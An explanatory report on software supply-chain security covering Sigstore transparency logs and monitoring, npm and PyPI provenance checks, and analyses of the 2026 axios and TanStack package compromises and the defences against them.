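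Each added level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one digest to the proof. A proof for a log of *n* entries therefore needs at most log₂ *n* digests, rounded up. For eight entries, the maximum is 3 digests. For a billion, it is 30, which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Auditors compare checkpoints to detect whether the operator has rewritten the log, because an inclusion proof doesn't prevent later changes. Suppose an auditor saved the root, h0123, when the log had four entries. When the log reaches eight, Rekor supplies h4567, and the auditor checks that H(h0123, h4567) equals the new root. If Rekor had changed any of the first four entries, the computed hash would not match the new root.

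A dishonest operator could still keep two internally consistent versions of the log, showing one to a victim and the other to everyone else. Independent parties called witnesses guard against this by co-signing checkpoints. A speaker at FOSDEM (2025), an open-source developer conference, described how this works in Sigsum, another signature log. The log sends its current state to the witnesses, and each one co-signs after checking that all the older entries are still there. An honest witness follows a single history, so it won't co-sign both versions. This protects the victim only if their software requires the co-signatures.

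### Where the verifier gets its own keys

All these checks rely on public keys for Fulcio, the certificate log, Rekor and the timestamp authority. Sigstore lists them in a file called the trusted root. Anyone who could replace that file could run a fake Fulcio and a fake Rekor, and every check would pass.

Sigstore distributes the file through The Update Framework (TUF), a set of protocols for delivering updates safely even when an attacker controls a server or some of the keys. Five people from different companies and universities hold Sigstore's top-level keys, which they established at a public ceremony. TUF accepts a new set of top-level keys only when enough holders of the current ones have signed it. A client with an old but genuine set can follow these signatures to the latest one. TUF's files also expire, so an attacker can't keep a client on an outdated copy forever.

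For AICR, the chain starts with a copy of the trusted root built into the program. The command `aicr trust update` fetches newer versions. Verification itself never uses the network, so it works in clusters without internet access and during Sigstore outages. However, if Sigstore withdraws a key, an offline machine will keep trusting it until somebody runs the update.

A fake copy of AICR could come with a fake trusted root, so the program can't be used to verify itself. AICR's install script uses Cosign to check the program first, but only if Cosign is already installed.

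### What Rekor v2 changed

Sigstore released version 2 of its log for general use on 10 October 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* presents it mainly as cheaper and simpler to run. The first version used a live database that answered requests one entry at a time. Version 2 publishes the tree and its entries as static files called tiles, which never change, so ordinary web caches can serve them.

Rekor v1 takes the time from its own clock and signs it in a receipt, but the Merkle tree data doesn't include it. Sigstore acknowledged in a post on trusted time that the operator could therefore change the time without detection. Rekor v2 provides no time, so the client has to use a separate timestamp authority. In NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, AICR refuses to sign if no authority is configured, because nobody could verify the result.

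Sigstore also starts a new log periodically and freezes the old one, which keeps each log small enough to read in full. NVIDIA describes the logs as yearly, but according to Sigstore's own project page they change about every six months. Clients find the current log's address in a configuration file distributed through TUF. According to the launch announcement, witnesses would "soon" become part of Rekor itself.

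According to the same announcement, there was no reason not to use version 2. In early 2026 Sigstore still planned to make it the default within months, but it has since decided to keep version 1 as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future. Version 2 requires changes to client software, as will the move to quantum-resistant signatures, so waiting may spare users one of the two disruptions. Users can still choose version 2, as NVIDIA did for AICR.

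### What a break-in gains

Sigstore's *Threat Model* considers a compromise of each service, of a user's account and of the TUF keys. An attacker who takes over an account can obtain certificates in its name, and one who controls the identity provider can do so for any of its users. Every check then passes, because Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof. The malicious certificate still appears in the certificate log, and the signature in Rekor, where the real owner can find them. Sigstore also advises protecting accounts with two-factor authentication, but this doesn't help when the account is a workflow, as in the TanStack attack of May 2026.

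*DiVerify* (2024) proposes requiring several independent proofs of identity before anyone can sign, so that compromising one identity provider isn't enough to sign. Its prototype runs on Sigstore and adds little delay. The idea is sound for people, who can confirm a signing from a second device, but a workflow has no such device, and an intruder inside it could probably collect all the proofs.

Control of Fulcio is worse, because the attacker can issue certificates in anyone's name without any login. Clients require a receipt from the certificate log, so the attacker has to publish each certificate or compromise that log too. The Rekor entry also includes the certificate, which gives the owner of the name another chance to notice it.

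An attacker who runs Rekor can't sign as NVIDIA, since Rekor holds no NVIDIA key and can't issue certificates. With version 1, the attacker could backdate an entry, which would make a stolen throwaway key useful after its certificate had expired. With version 2, backdating requires control of the timestamp authority. In either version, the attacker could give a victim a proof from a private copy of the log, which would hide a malicious signature from the identity's owner. Auditors who compare checkpoints can catch this, and witnesses make it much harder.

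The signing machine is the weakest point because it holds both the throwaway key and the token. An intruder in AICR's release workflow could sign a malicious program with NVIDIA's genuine identity, and the log entry would look like that of any other release. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) treats generating keys on the build machine as an avoidable risk and proposes generating them in a central, hardened service. This would keep the key from the intruder but wouldn't necessarily prevent a false signature, because an intruder with the token could ask the service to sign. A break-in at the service would also affect all its users at once.

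### Watching the log

Sigstore relies on owners noticing signatures they didn't make. According to its security model, misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor may go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. Monitoring matters more with keyless signing than it did with PGP because, once the signing process exits, there is no key left to audit and the log entry is the only lasting record of the signature's creation.

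Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on rekor-monitor, a program that checks the log for tampering and alerts people to new entries under their identity. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run it as a scheduled workflow. Sigstore (2026) reports that it is also having a website built for monitoring the log, and that an early version existed in the first quarter of 2026.

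Monitors can't search Rekor v1 by the identity in a certificate, so they have to read every entry from every user. When NVIDIA measured this, the v1 log was growing about 50 times faster than NVIDIA's monitor could read it. Rekor v2 supplies entries 256 at a time and is about a hundred times faster to scan, so the monitor can read entries roughly twice as fast as the log grows. This was NVIDIA's main reason for switching to v2.

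Rekor-monitor's scheduled workflow couldn't read the public version 2 log, because it takes the log's address from Sigstore's default configuration, which lists only version 1. So NVIDIA built its own tool on rekor-monitor's code. The tool looks for entries under AICR's release identity and compares their tags with a list of known releases. NVIDIA compiles that list from completed runs of the release workflow rather than from the repository's tags, because an intruder could add a tag to the repository in advance and suppress the alarm.

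The monitor will miss an attacker who signs a malicious program under the tag of an existing release, because it treats the entry as legitimate. A configuration mistake can also disable the monitor without warning. For example, an email address paired with GitHub's workflow issuer can never match an entry, so the monitor will always report that it found no problems.

Running two logs creates a more serious gap. `aicr verify` accepts entries from either, but NVIDIA's tool reads only version 2. An attacker with AICR's signing identity could record the malicious signature in version 1, where NVIDIA has found sustained monitoring impossible. Watching the certificate log as well would help, because the attacker needs a certificate from Fulcio whichever version of Rekor they use.

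When a monitor finds an unexplained entry, NVIDIA advises treating the identity as compromised. For a person, that means changing the account's credentials and ending its active sessions. For a workflow, it means treating the whole repository as compromised, replacing every secret the workflows can access and looking for runs that nobody started. Users may already have installed the malicious release by then, because monitoring detects a false signature only after Rekor has published it.

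### Names in a public record

Rekor entries are public and permanent. When a person signs through a browser login, the entry includes their email address. NVIDIA warns outside contributors to AICR about this and recommends signing from a workflow or with one of GitHub's no-reply addresses. NVIDIA's list of accepted contributors contains only a digest of each identity, but this adds little privacy because the full identity is in Rekor.

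A workflow's certificate reveals the repository, the name of the workflow file and the commit, and its timing shows when a company is preparing a release. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads* points out that attackers already use the certificate logs for websites to find and target newly created domains. Rekor is also easy to search in bulk. In August 2025, Sigstore announced a public copy of the log for researchers in BigQuery, Google's database service.

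A company can avoid this by running its own Fulcio and Rekor, but it has to direct signing to both. If an AICR user selects only a private Fulcio, the entry still goes to the public Rekor log. AICR also lets users sign with a conventional key and skip the log. That keeps the signature private, but leaves no trusted record of when it was made and no way to monitor for misuse of the key.

### Flaws in the verifying software

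A Sigstore client must perform many checks, and it can print "verified" even if it skips one. Until early 2026, Cosign could accept a bundle whose Rekor entry was unrelated to the artifact, the signature or the key, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-22703*, which lists versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 as fixed. An attacker still needed the victim's identity or key, but could use it without leaving an entry for the owner to find, which defeated monitoring, the only defence left at that point. Strobes' *CVE-2026-22703* adds that the flaw affected the default settings of Cosign 2 but not those of Cosign 3, and that Sigstore had fixed the same problem once before.

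Other flaws affected other checks:

- In April 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *Security features bypass in Cosign* (2026) reported that `cosign verify-blob-attestation` could accept an attestation of the wrong predicate type. This is the command NVIDIA recommends for checking the AICR program.
- Software using Sigstore's Go library can require entries in several logs, so that it needn't trust any one of them. A single compromised log could satisfy the requirement, according to OSV's *GO-2026-5952* (2026).
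- Sigstore's Python client didn't properly check the time at which Rekor v1 recorded an entry. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1923* (2026) rates this as low in severity and gives 3.6.0 as the first fixed version.
- The same client had a weakness in its login step, through which a malicious website could interfere with a signing in progress, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-24408* (2026) records.

Most of these flaws would help only an attacker who already had a stolen identity or a compromised log, but keyless signing is supposed to limit the damage in those situations. Users can reduce the risk by keeping their verifier up to date. NVIDIA's instructions require Cosign 3.0.1 or later. Version 3.0.1 is the oldest that can read the new bundles, but it has known flaws.

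### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute a private key from its public key for the algorithms Sigstore uses today. Sigstore (2025) did not yet consider this a major concern for ordinary users, but government deadlines for replacing such algorithms are approaching. A draft from the US standards institute NIST would deprecate existing algorithms by 2030 and disallow them by 2035. Rules for US national security systems require quantum-resistant algorithms in new products from January 2027.

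Sigstore chose ML-DSA, a signature algorithm that NIST standardised in 2024, for the first experiments. Its drawback is that the two stronger versions produce signatures of 3,309 and 4,627 bytes, compared with about 72 bytes for Sigstore's usual algorithm. A bundle contains several signatures, and Rekor stores some of them for every entry.

The services also had to support more than one algorithm. Trail of Bits replaced the single built-in choice with a list of fixed combinations of signature algorithm and hash function, and the operator configures which ones to accept. In a demonstration, a private Rekor instance rejected an entry signed with Sigstore's usual algorithm because the operator hadn't configured it to accept that algorithm.

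Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, compared three prototypes that add ML-DSA to different parts of the system:

| | Certificate | Rekor entry | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | 750 bytes | 1.7 KB | 6.5 KB |
| ML-DSA on the log's receipts and checkpoints | 750 bytes | 6.4 KB | 16.9 KB |
| ML-DSA in every certificate | 7.9 KB | 19.3 KB | 43.6 KB |
| One ML-DSA signature for a batch of certificates | 550 bytes | 490 bytes per certificate, in a batch of 295 | 15.1 KB |

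Protecting only the log is the least disruptive option. An attacker with a quantum computer could still forge certificates, but couldn't tamper with the log to hide them. Adding ML-DSA to every certificate prevents the forgery, and older clients can ignore the addition. Batching puts the certificates in a Merkle tree and signs only the root, which saves most of the space. But it needs a new certificate format and changes to every client, and signers must wait for a batch to fill.

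In all three prototypes, the signature on the artifact itself still uses today's algorithms. Hayden-IO argues in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm* that an attacker who recovers a signing key must still log any signature made with it, which exposes the attack. The proposal therefore begins with the log's checkpoints, which Rekor v2 would sign with both an existing algorithm and ML-DSA. This argument depends on someone monitoring the log.

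Transparency.dev reports that Tessera, the library underneath Rekor v2, now accepts ML-DSA keys and that test witnesses return ML-DSA co-signatures. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* proposes a redesign that would reduce the data needed for verification to a signed checkpoint and change the format of log entries to save space and protect users' privacy.

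## npm and PyPI: what provenance reveals when publishing credentials are stolen

npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages. When a project's CI workflow publishes to npm or PyPI, it can leave a signed record of where the release came from. A thief with a maintainer's token or account usually uploads from some other machine, which leaves no such record. The gap can give the theft away, but only if earlier releases had a record and somebody compares them.

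### Trusted publishing

A workflow that uploads packages used to need a publishing token, a kind of password for programs, which the maintainers stored on the build service. Anyone who copied the token could publish from anywhere. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts the workflow's OIDC identity instead. Earshot's maintainers would register their repository and the name of their workflow file with PyPI once. Each release then goes like this:

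1. The workflow requests an OIDC token from GitHub that identifies the repository and the workflow.
2. PyPI checks GitHub's signature on the token and compares its contents with the registration.
3. If they match, PyPI returns a short-lived upload credential with narrow permissions.
4. The workflow uses that credential to upload the package.

The aim, as Larson explains, is to stop sharing long-lived credentials with outside systems.

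npm, which GitHub owns, introduced the feature in July 2025. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) promised that npm would then accept a package only from the authorised workflow. The current documentation, npm's *Trusted publishers*, describes something weaker: npm accepts the workflow in addition to tokens and manual uploads. Unless the maintainer also changes a separate setting to disallow tokens, a stolen token works as well as it did before. npm has at least shortened the life of tokens. Under the rules in GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), new tokens that can publish expire within 90 days, where previously they could last forever.

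npm also offers staged publishing, in which the workflow uploads a release but a maintainer must approve it with a second factor before the public can install it. New registrations allow only staging unless the maintainer permits direct publishing too. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can't approve a staged release until npm has scanned it for malware.

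### What reaches the user

When a workflow on GitHub Actions or GitLab uses trusted publishing, the npm client automatically creates provenance, signs it with a keyless certificate and uploads it with the package. It doesn't do this for packages built from private repositories or on CircleCI, and maintainers can turn the feature off. PyPI's usual attestation ties the file to the workflow that published it but, unlike npm's provenance, doesn't describe the build.

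Both registries make these records public. npm also names the account behind each release, whereas PyPI names a publisher only for uploads that carry an attestation. Among npm packages that release regularly, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones.

An ordinary `npm install` or `pip install` compares the downloaded file with the digest that the registry lists. This catches a damaged download but not a file uploaded with stolen credentials, because the registry computes the digest from whatever it receives. Neither installer verified attestations by default when the registries introduced them. npm users can run `npm audit signatures` separately. Users of pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, can turn on a check, off by default, that compares a release's evidence with that of earlier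 releases.

### Two thefts in 2026

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, wrote a post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, quoted on a security mailing list. The attacker had gained access to Saayman's computer through impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting. According to the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, the same campaign targeted the maintainers of other major JavaScript packages, including Lodash and dotenv.

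The attacker changed the email address on Saayman's npm account, then bypassed the project's release workflow by uploading axios versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 from the command line, according to Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* (2026). Both versions depended on the package plain-crypto-js, which installed a program for controlling the victim's machine remotely. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* reports that the two versions stayed online for about three hours.

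Neither version had provenance or came from a trusted publisher, although axios had used trusted publishing for earlier releases. Anyone who compared the records could have seen the difference. People raised the alarm quickly, but the attacker also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and deleted their warnings. Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* adds that the first maintainer to respond had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so couldn't revoke its access.

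In 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of two packages on PyPI: LiteLLM, which lets developers call many companies' AI models through one interface, and the library of Telnyx, a communications company. The four malicious releases had no attestations, but neither did any earlier release of the two packages, so a user who checked the records would have seen nothing unusual.

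LiteLLM adopted attestations after the theft, but for a while, checking for missing attestations would have caused false alarms. Santos-Grueiro counted 56 harmless LiteLLM releases in the surrounding months that lacked the new attestations and would have triggered one.

### A rule against weaker evidence

In November 2025, pnpm introduced a setting called `no-downgrade`, which refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. It ranks the evidence *r* for each version: 2 for a trusted publisher, 1 for provenance alone and 0 for neither. (pnpm uses the order, and the numbers are only for illustration.) It blocks version *v* if

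```
r(v) < max r(u), over all versions u published before v
```

When *v* is a stable release, pnpm leaves test releases out of the comparison. In pnpm 10, one blocked package stops the whole installation.

To see how the rule affects ordinary installs, Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 others, drawn at random from those updated most recently. To see which attacks it catches, the study replayed the rule on 12 documented thefts between 2018 and 2026, with 41 malicious releases, and on 1,654 attacked packages from GitHub's database of npm malware. It also compared the evidence that five registries offer, using their release histories.

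The rule blocked 1.6% of the popular packages (95% interval 0.0–4.5%) and 7.6% of the recently updated ones (4.1–11.7%). The intervals are wide because a few releases caused most of the failures. In 15 of the 16 failures among popular packages, the blocked release was a dependency rather than the package itself. Version 6.3.1 of semver, a version-comparison library, caused 14 of the 16.

These problems affect developers who turned on the rule for extra safety, and many respond by making exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that use the rule, 994 of which exempt semver 6.3.1 by name. Exempting a single version is the careful approach, but another 290 repositories exempt every version of some package, so the rule would not guard them against a future theft of that package.

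### Why a backport looks like a theft

semver 6.3.1 is a security fix. In June 2023 the project repaired a flaw in version 7.5.2 and published it with provenance. Many programs still used the older 6.x versions, so in July a maintainer backported the fix, which means applying it to the older line, and published the result by hand. In pnpm's terms, *r*(7.5.2) is 1 and *r*(6.3.1) is 0. pnpm therefore refuses the fix as a "possible package takeover".

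A pnpm user asked the developers to compare releases only within the same major version, so that 6.3.1 would be compared only with other 6.x releases. A pnpm maintainer replied that a thief with a stolen token can publish under any major version. In the axios theft, for example, the attacker published 0.30.4 after the maintainers had published 0.30.3 by hand. Both releases listed the same account, and neither had provenance. pnpm's actual rule rejects both, whereas the user's proposed comparison would accept them.

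Over the whole study, comparing within each line would have cut the failures among popular packages from 16 to at least 2, and among recently updated packages from 76 to at least 31. But it would have caught 14 malicious releases in the replayed thefts instead of 17.

A project can also produce both kinds of evidence for the same fix. On 29 April 2026, the developers of uuid, a library that generates identifiers, applied a fix to three older release lines. They published 13.0.1 by hand, then 12.0.1 and 11.1.1 through their trusted publisher. pnpm blocked only 13.0.1. A person who saw all three releases would probably guess that 13.0.1 was genuine, but nothing in that version's own record showed it was. Five days later, the project published the fix again through its trusted publishing workflow, and pnpm accepted the new release.

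The attacker had changed the account's email address, and this public detail distinguished the two malicious axios releases. A rule that compares addresses would have flagged both, along with 17 further alerts in 12 packages across the study's samples. An attacker who knows about the rule can avoid it by leaving the address unchanged. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes a newer npm defence that can be avoided in the same way, which prevents high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after an email change.

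Santos-Grueiro recommends that registries publish how each uploader logged in. npm has data on whether a release came from a token, a person's interactive login or a trusted publisher, but its public records don't separate the first two. Publishing the login method would distinguish a maintainer's manual backport from an upload with a stolen token. It wouldn't have helped with axios if the attacker logged in to the account the way Saayman would. Disallowing tokens wouldn't stop account takeovers either. In the replay, it would have stopped the 20 malicious releases published with a token alone, but none of the 21 from accounts that the attacker had taken over.

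### What the rule catches

pnpm's rule can only notice missing evidence if an earlier release had some. Among the 1,654 attacked packages, 289 did, or 17.5%. That figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.5–43.9%, because two large campaigns supplied about half of the 289. Without them the share is 9.3%. It should rise as more packages adopt trusted publishing, but so should the number of blocked backports.

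In the replayed thefts, the rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. They came from five incidents:

| Package | Strongest earlier evidence | Releases flagged | How the attacker could have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics (PyPI, 2024) | attestation | 2 | not with the stolen token alone |
| @rspack/core (2024) | provenance | 1 | by adding provenance from another repository |
| eslint-config-prettier (2025) | provenance | 4 | by adding provenance from another repository |
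| nx (2025) | provenance | 8 | by adding provenance from another repository |
| axios (2026) | trusted publisher | 2 | by registering a new trusted publisher |

pnpm's ranking tests whether provenance exists, but not which repository it names. A thief with an npm token could have passed with genuine provenance from a repository of their own. The axios attacker held the whole account and could have registered that repository as a trusted publisher. In all, the attackers could have passed 15 of the 17 flagged releases with the access they already had.

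Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, is the exception because PyPI accepts attestations only from trusted publishers and the attacker used a leftover token. Two earlier malicious versions in the same attack came through the project's own workflow. None of the study's rules, including pnpm's, is designed to catch versions published this way. The malware database contains 119 such versions, published through the trusted publishers of 46 packages, and pnpm's rule flags none of them.

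Some of the evidence behind the 17 is indirect. Registries delete malicious releases, so Santos-Grueiro reconstructed their records from advisories and post-mortems, and in two of the five incidents inferred that provenance was missing. The 17 are therefore closer to an upper limit for attackers who don't try to hide. Few attackers needed to, because hardly anyone was checking provenance.

The closest fix is to check the repository as well as whether provenance is present. Santos-Grueiro replayed the releases under a policy in which each package declares its release workflow and the registry refuses anything else. This policy catches the same 17 releases and also rejects provenance from an attacker's own repository. But it refuses nearly all the manual backports that pnpm blocks, so projects would have to publish every fix through the workflow. Someone who controls the account could also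 edit the declaration. Santos-Grueiro suggests that registries delay such edits and record them in a public log, which would give users time to react.

### Waiting a day

Refusing to install any release less than a day old is a much simpler defence, and it did better. It would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the replayed thefts, whatever evidence they carried, because those releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting a week would have blocked 40.

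The five that a one-day delay doesn't reliably stop belong to eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core. pnpm's rule flags all five, so it is useful alongside a delay, though it is a poor substitute for one. A delay holds back urgent security fixes along with malware, and it relies on other people to find the malware first. Security companies scan new releases without waiting for customers to install them, so delays would probably still work if everybody used them, but slower and better-hidden attacks would go undetected until after the delay ended.

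pnpm has applied a one-day delay by default since version 11. The default is a loose one: if no older release fits, pnpm installs the new one anyway. Users who want a firm delay have to set it themselves.

### Pinning the exact signer

A stricter user could save the exact identity from one release's keyless certificate and require it for the next. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 165 packages with at least two keyless-signed releases. The check raised an alert at some point for 125 of them (75.8%), without any sign of an attack.

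Most of these alerts occur because the identity includes the Git branch or tag. A project that tags each release, as AICR does, gets a new identity every time, so the saved one no longer matches. Comparing identities without the branch or tag reduced the share of packages that raised an alert to 13.9%.

Ignoring provenance entirely is risky. On 1 June 2026, an attacker using a Red Hat maintainer's account created temporary branches in the company's repository, added a fake release workflow to them and published more than 30 npm packages containing a credential-stealing worm. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) points out that npm accepted the packages because trusted publishing allows a workflow with the right filename to publish from any branch. The packages' provenance was valid and recorded the unusual branch, which nobody checked.

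Santos-Grueiro suggests a compromise that requires the same repository and workflow file, accepts any tag, and checks the branch for projects that publish from branches. This would have flagged the Red Hat packages for users who knew which branches to expect. A pin that accepts any tag but otherwise keeps the full identity still raised alerts for 30.3% of packages, and someone would have to review those alerts.

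Pinning the account name instead does not help against these thefts, because the thief uses the maintainer's own account. The study could identify the publishing account for 21 of the malicious npm releases, and in every case that account had published the package before.

### A repository name that changes hands

Trusted publishing removes the token, but the registry still has to identify the right repository. In June 2026, researchers at Bloom Security told GitHub that npm was identifying repositories by name. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number as well as a name such as `example/earshot`, and includes both in its OIDC tokens. Bloom's Golan Myers told The Hacker News (*GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026) that npm recorded only the name, at least until the first release from that repository, so it could not tell whether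 the name now belonged to someone else.

An attacker could gain permission to publish an npm package without stealing anything if the maintainer had registered a repository with npm, never published from it, and later renamed or deleted it. The attacker would create a new repository under the old name, which had become available, and add a workflow file with the expected filename. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories.

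The malicious release would also have had valid provenance from the attacker's repository. Since that repository had taken over the expected name, a policy that checks only names would have accepted it. Sigstore's certificates include the permanent number too, so a verifier that saved and compared the number could have detected the change.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. The count excludes some heavily copied repositories whose names GitHub already retires. Myers said it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

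GitHub confirmed Bloom's report within three days and announced a fix on 2 October, almost four months after receiving it. A new registration now expires unless the project publishes from it within two days, and the first successful release ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity, according to npm's documentation. An attacker therefore has at most two days to exploit a new registration. In its statement to Zorz, GitHub didn't say whether it had also tied older registrations already in use to permanent repository identities.

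Bloom argues that AI coding agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install packages without a person reviewing each one. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. Bloom sells protection for such computers, so its figures deserve some caution, but an agent is no more likely than a hurried developer to inspect provenance.

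One change at npm does limit the damage. Packages can include scripts that run during installation. npm used to run these scripts automatically, but since 8 July 2026 it has run them only with permission (Rojas, 2026, *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*). Malicious code can still run later, when a program uses the package.

### Dependency confusion

In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes under the real package's name, as in the thefts, but in a different registry. Suppose Earshot's company keeps an internal JavaScript package called `earshot-player` in a private registry. An attacker learns the name, perhaps from an error message, and publishes a package with the same name and a very high version number on the public npm registry. If a company machine checks both registries, it may pick the attacker's package because of the higher version number.

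The security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated the attack against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations in 2021, and people still attempt it. The security company SafeDep has tracked one campaign since June 2025, with at least 96 packages aimed at more than 20 organisations. The packages send the developer's username and the computer's name to the person behind the campaign, who SafeDep thinks is probably a researcher or bounty hunter.

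SLSA argues that provenance at Build level 2, which npm's own provenance reaches, protects effectively against this attack. The attacker can copy the package's name but can't obtain provenance that names the company's repository, because the build service would record the attacker's repository instead.

McCann (2026) argues in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* that every major ecosystem is still exposed, because nothing on an installed package proves which registry supplied it. Provenance covers the build, so if a producer uploads one signed file to two registries, both copies have the same signatures. The existing defences are settings that tell the installer where to look, and if a setting is missing or wrong, the attack succeeds without warning. McCann proposes that every registry sign the packages it distributes. Users would save a fingerprint of the private registry's key for the company's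 package names, and the installer would reject any package with those names that the key hadn't signed.

A user who knows that `earshot-player` must come from the company's repository can reject the impostor by refusing any package without matching provenance. McCann is right that provenance doesn't identify the registry, but this check doesn't require it to. SLSA's argument therefore holds for users who enforce such a policy, but not for those who accept any valid provenance, because the attacker can supply some. pnpm's rule doesn't help either, since the impostor may have no earlier releases on the public registry to compare it with.

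SLSA's argument leaves out the fact that npm doesn't create provenance for packages from private repositories, which is where internal packages usually come from. The packages most at risk from dependency confusion therefore lack npm's built-in provenance. The company would have to produce its own attestations and make its installers check them.

McCann's scheme would work without provenance, and a single saved fingerprint could cover all the company's packages. But the fingerprint is also a setting, and McCann assumes an attacker who can tamper with the installer's configuration. The scheme therefore protects against that attacker only if they cannot change the saved fingerprint. It adds no protection on a machine where nobody has saved one.

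Registry signatures also don't protect against stolen credentials. McCann names only NuGet and Hex, the registries for .NET and Erlang packages, as addressing registry identity, but npm also signs every release with its own key. The malicious axios versions came from the real npm registry, so a check that they came from npm would have passed.

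## The TanStack attack of May 2026: malicious packages with valid provenance

TanStack is a family of open source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm within six minutes. The packages came from TanStack's own release workflow, and the attacker hadn't stolen a maintainer's password or an npm token. Because the packages carried valid provenance, a rule like pnpm's, which checks for missing evidence, would have let them through.

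### How the malware reached the release job

Anyone can copy (fork) a public GitHub repository, change the code and propose the change to the original project in a pull request. Workflows that test pull requests normally run with few permissions, because a stranger may have written the code. In 2020, GitHub added a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which runs a workflow with the original project's privileges. Maintainers needed it to label and comment on outsiders' pull requests automatically (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*). The trigger becomes dangerous when the workflow also runs the outsider's code.

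One of TanStack's workflows did that. It measured how a pull request would change the size of the finished library, and to measure this it had to build the proposed code. TanStack's *Postmortem*, dated the day of the attack, gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

1. At about 10:49, the attacker opened a pull request. TanStack's ordinary tests waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came, but the size check started at once.
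2. At 11:11, the attacker added malicious code to the pull request. The size check built the code and so ran it.
3. At 11:29, GitHub saved files that the code had tampered with to the project's cache, which keeps downloaded libraries so that later runs needn't fetch them again. Two minutes later, the attacker removed the code and closed the pull request, which now appeared to change nothing.
4. At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache, and the malware ran inside the release job.
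5. The malware took the job's OIDC token and used it to upload packages straight to npm at 19:20. A second merge had started another release run, and the malware in that run uploaded a second version of each package at 19:26.

The size check's author had seen the risk and given the job read-only permissions. But those permissions don't cover the cache, which GitHub writes with a separate token, and the size check shared its cache with the release workflow.

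The release job had permission to request OIDC tokens because trusted publishing requires it. Malware running inside such a job can use a token immediately, so the token's short lifetime only protects against later use. When npm introduced trusted publishing in 2025, GitHub had promised credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". TanStack concluded that any code running in an authorised workflow can obtain permission to publish, and that nobody reviews the individual release.

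According to TanStack, the attack needed all three weaknesses: the privileged workflow, the shared cache and the exposed token. All three were already known. Houwing traces the first to a 2021 warning from GitHub's security researchers and the second to Adnan Khan, who showed in 2024 that even a read-only workflow could poison the cache. In December 2024, attackers used a poisoned cache to get malware into Ultralytics' release workflow. The TanStack attacker extracted the token with a script copied word for word from a March 2025 attack, including the comment that credited its source.

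The postmortem is an early account that lists open questions, such as how many people had downloaded the malicious versions. Its summary and timeline also credit different outside researchers with the discovery. But the GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) gives the same three steps and counts, and adds that the attacker never modified the release workflow.

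### The spread to AI companies

The malware ran when someone installed an affected package. It collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, then looked up the victim's other npm packages and published infected versions of them. Security researchers call the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud, after an earlier npm worm.

*Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists Mistral AI's client library, on npm and PyPI, among the infected packages, along with `guardrails-ai` on PyPI, a library that checks the output of language models. For the whole wave, NewMaxx counts at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI as of 12 May, but warns that totals varied between security companies and were still changing. SLSA counts more than 170 packages. The figures for TanStack aren't in dispute, and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack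 That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) repeats the count of 84 versions.

The malware also reached two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), it got into a limited set of internal code repositories and took a small number of credentials. These repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced the certificates. It found no evidence that the attacker had reached user data, altered its software or signed anything with the old certificates.

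These were conventional, long-lived certificates, and replacing them was slow. Revoking the macOS certificate immediately could have blocked new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine apps, so OpenAI gave users until 12 June to update. Until then it relied on notarization, an Apple approval step. By default, macOS blocks apps that haven't been notarized. With Sigstore, OpenAI would have had no stored certificate to replace, but the attacker was able to sign malware in TanStack's name even though TanStack had no stored signing key.

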